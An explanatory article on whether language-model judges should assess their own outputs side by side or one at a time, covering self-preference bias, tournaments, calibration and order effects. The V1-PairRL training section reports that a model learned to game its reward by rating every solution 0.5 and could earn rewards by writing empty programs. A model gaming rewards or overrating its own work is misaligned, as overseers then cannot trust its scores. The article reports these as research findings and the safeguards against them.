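# Should an AI judge its own outputs by comparing them or one at a time?

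## How a model judges its own work

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text and then writes its own, such as answers, summaries or computer code. It can also grade text. Given a question, an answer and an instruction to assess the answer, it returns a score or a verdict, usually with reasons. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge, and they use such judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge is often the same model that wrote the output. Whoever builds such a system must decide whether to show the judge one output at a time or two or more side by side.

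### Where models judge themselves

In critique and revision, a model writes a draft, looks for faults in it, and writes a new version. For example, after drafting a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, it might notice that the letter never asks for a repair date and write a second version that does. In the Self-Refine procedure (2023), one call to the model produces a draft, and a separate call criticises it and judges whether it is correct. If the critic rejects the draft, another call revises it, and the loop continues until the critic approves or the budget runs out. According to *ATLAS* (2026), the critic frequently approves the first draft, so on most questions the procedure stops after one round of feedback. *RefineBench* (2025), a test of how well models improve their own answers, also lets the model decide when to stop, prompting it to continue unless there is "absolutely nothing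 left to refine".

Revision involves a further judgment that is easy to overlook, namely whether the new version should replace the old one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 openly available models reconsider their answers without any new evidence. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, which lifted its accuracy from 17% to 43%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, repaired the same share of its wrong answers (35%) and spoiled a much smaller share of its right ones (5%, against 19%). It still ended up slightly worse. It had started with about 89% of its answers right, so it had far more to lose:

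change in accuracy = (share wrong × repair rate) − (share right × damage rate)

A system that always keeps the revision has therefore made a judgment by default, and sometimes a bad one.

Models also judge replies using written principles. Suppose a person asks how to clear a blocked sink and the model writes two replies, one of which recommends mixing bleach with another cleaner. The model checks both against a principle about avoiding danger and marks the safer reply as better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution, a document of principles, to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Some principles are worded as comparisons, such as "Choose the response that is most fair and impartial", which is on a list that Anthropic (2023) drew up from public input.

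The remaining use is verification, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and then picks one. For example, when a user wants a script that renames holiday photos by date, the system might have the model write eight scripts and choose one to hand over. If every attempt ends in a short final answer, as in much of mathematics, the system can take a vote. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *V1* that voting does not work for tasks without such an answer, and there the model has to examine its own attempts. Researchers measure the possible gain with pass@N, the share of tasks on which at least one of N attempts is correct. No method of selection can do better than that, and a system can match it only by recognising a correct attempt whenever there is one. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) report that counting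 any success in five attempts raises the pass rate on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

### The formats

As an example, a judge might evaluate two answers to the question "How do I boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft?" Answer A is "Lower it into boiling water for six minutes, then cool it under the tap." Answer B is "Boil it for six minutes." The table shows what the judge might return in each format, with invented scores.

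| Format | What the judge sees | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated judging | A alone; B alone in another conversation | A: 8 out of 10. B: 8 out of 10. |
| Comparative judging | A and B together | A is better. |
| Joint scoring | A and B together | A: 9 out of 10. B: 6 out of 10. |
| Rubric | One answer and a checklist: right time? water already boiling? cooling? | A: yes, yes, yes. B: yes, no, no. |

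Isolated judging is also called "pointwise" evaluation or "direct assessment", and comparative judging is also called "pairwise" evaluation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) treats rubrics as a separate format, but a judge usually applies a rubric to one output at a time, which makes this a more structured kind of isolated judging. The system then combines the verdicts into one number using a weighted sum, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes. If the right cooking time counts double, A earns 4 points and B earns 2.

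Joint scoring is often called "pairwise". The prompt that Singh and colleagues call pairwise shows the judge two solutions and asks it to rate each from 1 to 10, and the solution with the higher rating wins. Their isolated prompt uses the same scale and almost the same instructions, so their experiment mainly varies whether the judge sees a competing solution. Buvanesh and colleagues show the judge four solutions at once.

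Separate scores don't reliably predict which of two outputs a judge will prefer in a direct comparison, even though the scores imply an order. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4 when it sees them separately, then fail to prefer the first consistently when it sees them together.

### Better, or good enough

Suppose the two answers had been "boil it for twelve minutes" and "boil it for twenty minutes". A competent judge would prefer twelve, even though neither would produce a soft yolk.

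Ranking accuracy is how often a judge places a better output above a worse one. Buvanesh and colleagues measure its opposite, ranking error, which is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution in which the incorrect one scores at least as high. Judging whether an output is good enough requires a threshold and a score that means the same thing every time. The relevant property is calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which a judge gives an 80% chance of being right should be right.

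A judge can rank texts tolerably well but still be bad at deciding which ones meet a threshold. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 Portuguese-language student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All twelve agreed with the human scores to a similar degree, with correlations between .47 and .56, yet the harshest and the most generous differed by 219 points on average, so the choice of judge could decide who passed. Tying the scores to a sample of human-graded essays cut the worst-case share of wrongful fails from 56% to 10%. The models were grading students' essays rather than their own work, but the gap between how well a judge ranks texts and how well it sets their scores does not depend on who wrote them.

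A judge can also fail at both. In one programming problem from Singh and colleagues, a small model wrote sixteen solutions, of which one was correct, and in isolation it gave all sixteen a 10 out of 10. The scores contained no information about the order, and they were wildly overconfident about the level. (The rule for breaking ties happened to land on the correct solution, while the joint-scoring tournament chose a wrong one.)

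A model needs only a ranking to pick the best of eight scripts or label the better of two replies. It needs a threshold to decide whether to stop revising, or to report that all eight scripts are broken. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes a similar distinction, associating pairwise judging with collecting preferences and isolated scoring with work that needs calibrated absolute judgments, such as educational grading.

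### What the judge compares the output with

When a model selects among its own attempts, the candidates answer the same request and tend to share a style, so a preference for that style helps all of them.

When a model revises its work, it compares a new version with its own earlier draft. It wrote both, but the new version comes later and often answers a critique that the model also wrote. The wording of the revision instruction can affect which version it chooses. Zhang tried five instructions on the same initial answers to the reading questions. Compared with the milder instructions, the more forceful demands to switch spoiled more additional right answers than they corrected additional wrong ones. It may also matter whether the model can see the conversation in which it wrote the draft. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following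 Revision*, offered a proven correction both to the model that had just written the draft and to a different model in a new conversation without that history. They detected no difference in how often the two refused it.

Third, a model may compare its own output with one from another model or a person, as it does whenever it ranks competing systems that include itself. Here, any preference the judge has for its own style favors only its own output.

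### A simple equation

A small model of the judge makes the difference between these cases exact:

score = quality + leniency + noise

Quality is the score an output deserves. Leniency is a constant amount by which the judge overrates a class of outputs, such as its own. Noise is the variation in the score from one reading to the next. For example, a judge might overrate its own work by 2 points, with noise that averages out to zero.

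| Output | Quality | Leniency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own sample X | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| The model's own sample Y | 5 | +2 | 7 |
| Another author's answer Z | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The leniency cancels out when the model compares X and Y, because it adds 2 points to both scores and they still differ by 1, as the qualities do. It doesn't cancel out when the model scores a sample alone, so with a pass mark of 6, Y passes when it should fail. It also distorts comparisons with another author's work, so Y beats Z by a point despite being a point worse. Averaging many scores doesn't fix these last two errors, because it reduces the noise but not the 2-point leniency.

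If the judge were equally generous to everyone, Z would also gain 2 points and every comparison would come out right, but the pass mark would still give wrong results. Pombal and colleagues therefore separate general leniency from self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own outputs above others' by more than their quality warrants. They divide the rate at which a judge overestimates its own outputs by the rate at which it overestimates those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. General leniency alone can be large. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated that, in cases where a judge's verdict does not track the truth, one model calls the answer correct 87% of the time and another 99%.

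The equation simplifies models that statisticians already use. Many-facet Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, subtracts a rater's severity from the quality of the text, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to LLM judges. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit a regression with separate terms for a judge's overall generosity and for the bonus it gives its own outputs. In their illustration, a judge gives 0.65 to its own output and 0.40 to another model's, although both have a quality of 0.5. They also show that such a study needs an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings, because a judge that scores its own answer highest may be biased or may have written the best answer.

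This account is idealised, and how far it holds is an empirical question. On a scale that stops at 10, a judge that is 2 points too lenient gives 10 to answers that deserve 8 and 9, so the difference between them disappears. A model may also be more lenient towards some of its own answers than others, such as a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy correct one, and then the leniency no longer cancels when the answers are compared. Consistent with this, Buvanesh and colleagues found that some wrong solutions kept outranking correct ones however many of the model's repeated judgments were averaged, which equal leniency plus noise cannot explain. The format can also change how the judge assesses quality itself. One wrong solution to a competition problem averaged 9.95 out of 10 over twenty readings on its own and 2.60 over twenty readings in random groups of four.

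### What comparisons can reveal

Comparative judging produces wins and losses, and the standard way to turn them into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives each output a quality, here *a* for output A and *b* for output B, and makes the chance of a win a logistic function of the difference:

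P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal qualities give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The model assumes that the verdicts reflect a single underlying ranking. For sixteen outputs, it replaces 120 separate win probabilities with 15 free parameters, and it cannot represent a true cycle, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Li and colleagues note that LLM judges produce cycles, but a cycle in the verdicts can arise by chance when the underlying preferences have none. If three outputs are equally good and a single coin flip decides each pair, the verdicts form a cycle a quarter of the time. Brocai and Becker (2026) therefore argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that inconsistency between closely matched outputs is to be expected and reduces ranking accuracy only slightly.

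A deeper limit is that the formula depends only on the difference between two scores. If A has quality 6 and B has quality 5, A wins 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both, or subtracting 50 from both, leaves the difference at 1 and the chance at 73%, so we can't tell these cases apart however many comparisons we collect. Statisticians therefore fix the level by convention, for instance by making all the scores sum to zero, which *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends because it keeps the estimates most precise. The same limit applies to a preference model, which learns from comparisons to give any single output a numerical score. If all its training pairs consist of two replies to the same request, the added constant can differ from one request to the next, so a 3 on one request need not mean the same as a 3 on another.

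Singh and colleagues cite this property as a reason to distrust isolated scores, which they say lack a common scale. But the mathematics shows only that a record of wins and losses can't determine the absolute level of the scores. It doesn't cover a judge that scores one output against an outside standard, such as a rubric or a probability of being correct. Only experiments can settle whether such a judge applies its standard consistently. Comparisons can recover an absolute level if they include a reference output that is only just acceptable and its score is set at zero, so that anything above zero passes. Someone must first make an absolute judgment about which output is only just acceptable.

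## The case for comparing outputs

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to say how good either one is. Supporters of comparative judging argue that the same holds for language models. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, give the example of an optometrist, who shows patients pairs of lenses and asks which is better instead of asking for their prescription. The patient can answer without knowing what perfect vision would look like. Similarly, a model might pick the better of two programs without a common scale, which Singh and colleagues say isolated scores lack.

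Comparing also removes any error that affects both outputs equally, such as equal leniency towards all of a model's own attempts or a change in strictness between conversations. For example, a judge might take off 2 points for missing comments in one conversation and none in the next. Two uncommented programs may then get different scores if it reads them separately, but it is more likely to treat them alike if it reads them together.

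A second attempt can also show the judge where to look for a mistake. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) points out that models often overlook errors when they search a whole answer, but can identify an error once they know its location. A disagreement between two answers suggests a location. For example, suppose one answer puts 3 March 2028 three days after 28 February and another puts it four days after. Each looks plausible alone, but the one-day difference prompts the judge to check whether 2028 is a leap year. It is, so the second answer is correct.

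Guan and Du describe a real case in which an AI judge compared two solutions to a counting problem. The task was to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted separately. The working was almost identical, but one solution counted the seven rotations of each arrangement as one, so its answer was 8 instead of 56. The judge preferred the correct solution with four of the five prompts used to compare them, and found no difference with the other.

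This benefit disappears when both attempts contain the same mistake. If both answers had said three days, comparing them would not have pointed to the leap day. Attempts by one model may well share mistakes. Zhao and colleagues themselves use comparison only as a last step. In their system, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, checks each of its 200 answers many times in isolation. The system then directly compares only the answers whose average scores are within 0.05 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

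### When comparing is more accurate than scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that if people make larger errors when they score, their scores may not contain more information than comparisons, even though scores can be sorted into an order. They ran seven experiments with 100 people each, randomly assigning each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then sorted the numbers into an order and counted a tie as half an error.

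| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring, then sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often people disagreed with each other. Comparing produced fewer errors on every task, by 2 to 29 points. The people who compared also finished sooner, although each of their answers covered two items.

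A single comparison still reveals less than a single accurate score, since it doesn't show how large the difference is. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how much error remains after many judgments of each kind. In their model, a score is the true quality plus random noise of size *s*. A comparison depends on the true difference in quality plus random noise of size *c*, but reveals only which item came out ahead. If *n* judgments are spread evenly over *d* items, the average squared error in the estimated qualities is:

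scoring: d × s² / n

comparing: K × d × c² / n

For example, 48 scores spread over 16 programs, with a noise of 1.5 points, give an average squared error of 16 × 2.25 / 48 = 0.75. The errors of both formats grow with the number of items and shrink with the number of judgments in the same way, so a larger budget alone doesn't favor either format. The better choice depends on the noise in each kind of judgment and on K, which varies with how far apart the items' qualities are relative to the noise.

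The theorem doesn't establish how much less noisy comparisons must be, because it gives only upper and lower bounds for K that differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Shah and colleagues recommend testing both formats on a few items with known answers, and preferring comparison if its noise is low enough. The theorem also concerns estimating quality, which is harder than picking a winner. If comparisons had no noise, the better output would win every time, which would give the exact order but little information about the gaps. That order would be all we need to choose the best of eight scripts, even though it would be a poor way to estimate their quality.

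### V1: a tournament between a model's own attempts

Whether language models are less noisy when they compare is a matter for experiment. Singh and colleagues tested it in March 2026 with V1-Infer, a procedure that lets a model hold a tournament between its own solutions. It works as follows:

1. The model writes N solutions to a problem, and each solution starts with a score of 0.5.
2. The same model reads two solutions together and rates each from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins.
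3. The procedure weights the result by the gap between the ratings divided by 9, which is the largest possible gap. Every result has a weight of at least 0.1, even a tie.
4. A solution's score is the share of its total weight that comes from wins, with a tie counting as half a win.
5. In the coverage rounds, every solution meets at least two opponents, so that no solution's score depends on a single match.
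6. The remaining comparisons go to Swiss-style rounds, named after a format used in chess tournaments. The procedure sorts the solutions by score and pairs each one with a close rival.
7. When the budget runs out, the solution with the highest score wins.

Suppose a solution wins one comparison by 8 to 5 and loses another by 6 to 7. The weights are 3/9 and 1/9, so its score is:

(3/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0) / (3/9 + 1/9) = 0.75

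A plain win rate would be 0.5. The weighting counts a clear win as stronger evidence than a narrow loss. The Swiss-style rounds follow a similar logic, since a match between a strong solution and a weak one has a predictable result, so it provides little information.

The experiments covered competition mathematics and programming. They tested two openly available OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each problem had 16 candidate solutions and a budget of 16, 32 or 48 comparisons. The table shows the gain in accuracy over isolated judging, in percentage points.

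| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | +8.6 | +4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | +10.0 | +6.7 |

The isolated judge rated each solution once, which takes 16 calls to the model, so some of these gains could come from extra computation. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the formats with 64 calls each, including the calls used to write solutions. With isolated judging, the model wrote 32 solutions and rated each one, while with V1-Infer it wrote 16 solutions and made 48 comparisons. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on the programming benchmarks with isolated judging and 45% with V1-Infer.

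This test doesn't cover using the extra calls to repeat the isolated ratings and average them. Buvanesh and colleagues tried that at equal dollar cost. Judging solutions together reduced ranking errors, but on LiveCodeBench v6, repeated isolated ratings reached about the same peak accuracy as V1-Infer.

Singh and colleagues also tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from software projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug and then chose between them without running any code. It chose a working patch for 33.3% of the bugs when it compared patches and for 28.3% when it judged each one in isolation. Taking the first patch worked for 26.3%. One bug made the web framework Django show the wrong format in an error message about durations. The model chose a patch that only added a help text when judging in isolation, but one that also corrected the message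 when comparing. On another Django bug, comparison led it to choose an elaborate patch that caused new errors over a simple one that worked, which suggests that apparent thoroughness can act as a distractor feature.

### Training one model to write and compare

V1-PairRL, the second part of Singh and colleagues' work, trains a single model to write solutions and to judge them in pairs. It uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that earns a model high rewards across many tasks. During training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote four solutions to each programming problem, and automatic tests checked which were correct. The model then rated the solutions in pairs. A rating earned a reward only if it fell within 0.2 of the correct value, which was 0 for a wrong solution and 1 for a correct one.

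Both this threshold and the choice of pairs prevent the model from earning rewards without improving. Without the threshold, it learned to rate every solution 0.5, which is never badly wrong but doesn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Every pair had to contain at least one correct solution, because otherwise the model could write empty programs and earn rewards for recognising that they fail.

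V1-PairRL rewards the model according to how close each rating is to the truth, even when both solutions in a pair are correct and there is no right order. It therefore trains the model to apply an absolute standard while looking at two solutions, not just to rank them.

Singh and colleagues trained a second model the same way, except that it rated solutions one at a time. The model trained on pairs was more accurate by 6.5 points on LiveCodeBench v5 (53.9% against 47.4%), by 6.8 points on v6 and by 7.3 points on CodeContests. Each model used its own format when choosing between its attempts, so the gap combines the effects of training and final selection. On CodeContests, the model trained on pairs led by about 6 points even on single attempts, so most of its lead there probably comes from writing better programs.

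Learning to compare seems to have improved the model's solutions more generally. Singh and colleagues also trained a model only to write solutions, with eight per problem instead of four solutions and four judgments. On single attempts, the model trained on pairs beat it by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 2.7 on v6 and 8.7 on CodeContests.

### How much of the advantage comes from ties

When isolated judging gives several solutions the same score, the system needs another way to choose between them. In one of Singh and colleagues' programming problems, 14 of 16 solutions were correct. The isolated judge gave 10 out of 10 to fifteen of the 16, including one that checked the wrong character in a string, and the system picked that one because it came first in the list. Comparison correctly placed both wrong solutions last, but choosing at random among the fifteen would also have been right 14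 times out of 15. On a different problem, nine of the twelve solutions that received a 10 were wrong, so a random choice would usually have failed.

Ties matter even more in an experiment from *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write 20 programs for a problem, compare them, and rewrite the better ones using criticism from the comparisons. The experiment tested both ways of judging on 500 pairs of programs, each with one that had passed a private set of tests and one that had failed. When the judge saw one program at a time, it answered yes or no to whether the program was correct. It was right about 96.4% of the programs that had passed but only 62.2% of those that had failed, and it was right about both programs in 59.2% of pairs. When it compared the two programs directly, it picked the right one in 86.2% of pairs.

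Zhou and colleagues present this as 86% against 59%, a gap of 27 points. But the isolated judge had to get two verdicts right, while the comparing judge only had to choose one of two programs. Someone who guessed at random would get 25% on the first task and 50% on the second. Their percentages are enough to work out what happened in the other pairs:

| Verdict on the accepted program | Verdict on the wrong program | Share of pairs | Resulting order |
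|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 59.2% | Right |
| Correct | Correct | 37.2% | Tie |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.0% | Tie |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.6% | Reversed |

The second row is 96.4 − 59.2, the third is 62.2 − 59.2, and the fourth is the remainder. If a coin toss breaks the ties, isolated judging picks the accepted program in 59.2 + 40.2 / 2 = 79.3% of pairs, and the gap shrinks from 27 points to about 7. This recalculation isn't in *OpenDeepThink*, but it treats ties as Shah and colleagues did.

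The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparing judge could also declare a tie, and the paper doesn't state how ties were counted. If they were counted as errors, breaking them by coin toss would also raise the 86.2%, and the gap could be as large as 14 points. Even so, isolated judging almost never reversed the order. Its weakness was approving too many wrong programs, which a finer scale or repeated judgments might partly correct.

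Results from the full system are similar. On the 64 hardest problems, Zhou and colleagues had the judge assess each of the 20 original programs 14 times in isolation, and its top choice was right 26% of the time. A light round of comparisons on the same programs was no more accurate, at 23%, but it took 40 judgments per problem instead of 280. After several rounds of rewriting, their system reached 50%. A rival system that also rewrote its programs but chose between them with isolated votes reached 41%, from a pool of programs that was nearly as good (33% correct, against 36%). This is the best evidence in the paper that comparison selects better, although the 9-point gap amounts to about six problems.

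### Comparing one criterion at a time

A judge told only to choose the better answer has to decide what counts as better. Guan and Du instead use five judging prompts, each covering one aspect or way of checking, such as logical soundness or a search for mistakes. The judge votes once under each prompt in every match of a knockout tournament. Their isolated baseline uses the same judge and prompts, but the judge approves or rejects one solution at a time under each prompt, and the solution with the most approvals wins.

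When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight of its own attempts, comparing them beat approving or rejecting each one separately by 3 to 11 points on the four benchmarks with right and wrong answers. For GPT-5-mini, the gain was 1 to 7 points. Ties may again explain part of these gains, since five yes-or-no votes can produce only six different totals.

The same experiments also provide evidence against comparison without specific criteria. Guan and Du replaced the five specific prompts with five runs of a general question about which solution was better, and had smaller models judge the work of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. In nine of ten cases, the general comparison did worse than isolated approval with specific criteria. On competition problems from the AIME, for example, it chose a correct solution by GPT-5.2 for 69% of problems, against 78% for isolated approval and 83% for comparison with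 specific criteria. In these tests, specific criteria helped more than the side-by-side format, and using both worked best.

### Order effects

A judge comparing two outputs has to read one first, and the order can change its verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed its verdict on which answer was better in 25% of pairs, Qwen3-4B in 44% and Llama 3 8B in 76%.

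Larger models are usually less affected by the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. This measure understates the problem, because a judge that wrongly favours the first answer half the time and the second the other half would score zero.

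The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four judges to choose between summaries of news articles that were very similar in length and content. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article could reverse the preference. In Guan and Du's experiments, GPT-5-mini chose the first solution 32% of the time when it judged GPT-5.2's answers to AIME problems, but 68% of the time when it judged Qwen3-8B's answers to HMMT problems. A fixed correction for each judge would therefore not work.

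The usual remedy for order bias is to ask twice, with the order swapped. Guan and Du keep a preference only if both orders agree, and otherwise choose at random. This turns a systematic error into a random one, which further comparisons can average out. Asking twice also doubles the compute, and if the judge's preference changes with the order on half the pairs, it provides no information about those pairs. Zhou and colleagues use less compute by randomising the order and asking once. Zarei and colleagues reduced the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% by letting the judge answer "equal" and having it assess each criterion before deciding.

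Judging outputs one at a time also has order effects when the judge works through a list. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering a rubric changed which candidate came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. But the effects of position can cancel out the benefit of seeing the candidates together. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) studied models trained to score options. On one set of selection tasks, isolated scoring was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the best method that saw all the options at once. The paper attributes part of this gap to sensitivity to position. On tasks of choosing a software tool, seeing the options together worked slightly better.

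### Circular preferences

A tournament makes sense only if the judge's preferences are reasonably consistent. If they form a cycle, the winner of a knockout depends on which outputs are compared first. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines such cycles when a judge ranks whole models by comparing their answers to a shared set of instructions. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the problem as serious, noting that even GPT-4 showed it and that earlier attempts to fix it with six different prompts had limited success.

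More recent measurements are less alarming. Guan and Du found that between 89% and 98% of triples of solutions had a consistent order, depending on the judge and the criterion, compared with the 75% expected from coin tosses. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of triples after removing every verdict that changed when the two options swapped places. For some judges, this left fewer than 165 of 800 triples, so the result mainly shows that a judge's stable preferences rarely conflict.

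Cycles and ordinary mistakes both make the result depend on the draw. Guan and Du reran their knockout with five random draws, and accuracy on HMMT problems differed by 4.3 points between the best and worst. Their method's lead over isolated approval on those problems was only 3.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 4.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a single draw is weak evidence of that lead. A system can reduce this dependence by giving every solution several opponents and combining the results, as V1-Infer does with weighted scores and *OpenDeepThink* does with the Bradley–Terry model.

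### The number of comparisons

N outputs form N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is 28 pairs for 8 outputs, 120 for 16 and 8,128 for 128. Judging outputs one at a time takes only N readings. If the computation needed for comparison grew this quickly in practice, comparison would be useful only for small sets.

However, a system rarely needs to compare every pair. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) treat ranking as a sorting problem in *Aligning with Human Judgement*. If preferences are consistent, a standard sorting method ranks N outputs in roughly N log N comparisons, or under 900 for 128 outputs. They also propose ranking a small sample first and then placing each remaining output within that ranking, so that the number of comparisons grows almost in proportion to N. These shortcuts require a consistent judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that language models may not be consistent. Finding only the best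 output takes even fewer comparisons, since a knockout tournament needs N−1. V1-Infer uses between one and three comparisons per solution.

Each comparison is also longer than an isolated judgment. A knockout between eight solutions has seven matches, and if the judge reads both solutions in both orders, that makes 28 readings instead of 8. Guan and Du give a figure of up to about four times as much input text. Knockouts are also slower, because each round can start only after the previous one finishes, while isolated judgments can all run at once.

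It is less clear which pairs a judge should compare when compute is limited. Singh and colleagues found that pairing close rivals gave 76.3% accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, against 72.5% for random pairs, a difference of five problems out of 131. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairing did better overall when both methods used the same compute. They suggest that close rivals are harder to tell apart, so the judge's verdicts on them vary more from one reading to the next.

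## The case for judging each output alone

Supporters of judging each output alone start from cases where a system has to decide whether to hand over an answer, keep working on it or ask a person for help. If a model writes eight scripts for renaming holiday photos and all eight delete some of the photos, comparing the scripts will still select one as the best, though none is fit to hand over.

### Deciding with a threshold

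How sure the system needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a working script saves the user 10 minutes, while a faulty one costs 90 minutes of restoring files. If *p* is the chance that the script works, handing it over is worthwhile when:

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 90

Suppose a working script saves 10 minutes and a faulty one wastes 90. The system should then release a script only if its chance of working is above 90%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a success. If the best of eight scripts has a 60% chance of working, the system should withhold it, even if it beat the other seven. If the judge wrongly put that chance at 95%, the system would release the script and lose 30 minutes on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 90 = −30).

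An isolated verdict also doesn't depend on which other outputs are in the pool. In comparisons, a mediocre script can win all its matches or none, depending on whether the other seven scripts are broken or good, so its win rate in one pool is a poor guide to how it would do in another. Adding a ninth script to isolated judging also takes only one more reading instead of a new set of matches.

Isolated scores are also easier to audit, because a person can check each one against a written standard. In *RealMath-Eval*, experts and four AI judges marked 224 high-school students' answers to mathematics problems using the same step-by-step marking scheme. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, the two humans gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. The AI judges were off by at least two points on 26% to 49% of the answers, depending on the model. The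 scheme also helped the researchers trace the mistakes. Of Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large errors, 26 concerned how severely to penalise a student's error, and the model often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there.

These results count against the judges, but the audit could find the problem only because each mark had a stated meaning. The judges were also more accurate on solutions written by language models, which are closer to a model's own outputs than students' answers are. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 13% of the model-written solutions and 29% of the students' answers.

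### Measuring calibration

The threshold rule works only if the judge is well calibrated. The usual measure of how far a judge falls short is expected calibration error. To calculate it, we sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

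In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each one and then tried to settle them all. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or badly worded, 87 remained. The model settled nine of them, with computer-checked proofs.

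| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share settled | Gap (points) | Contribution to the error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 | 23.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 | 12.4 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 | 10.7 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 | 4.1 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 | 1.0 |

The first row, for example, has a gap of 47.7 points and contains 42 of the 87 conjectures, so it contributes 47.7 × 42 / 87 = 23.0 points to the total calibration error of about 51 points. If the probabilities had been accurate, the model would have settled about 54 conjectures.

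The forecasts were much better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating each one's chance of being settled. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore have used the forecasts to choose which conjectures to try first, but not to tell which were likely to be settled.

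The study probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the model chose the conjectures itself. When a model picks the conjectures that look easiest, it tends to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated. The model also made these forecasts before it had written a proof, whereas a judge has a finished output to examine.

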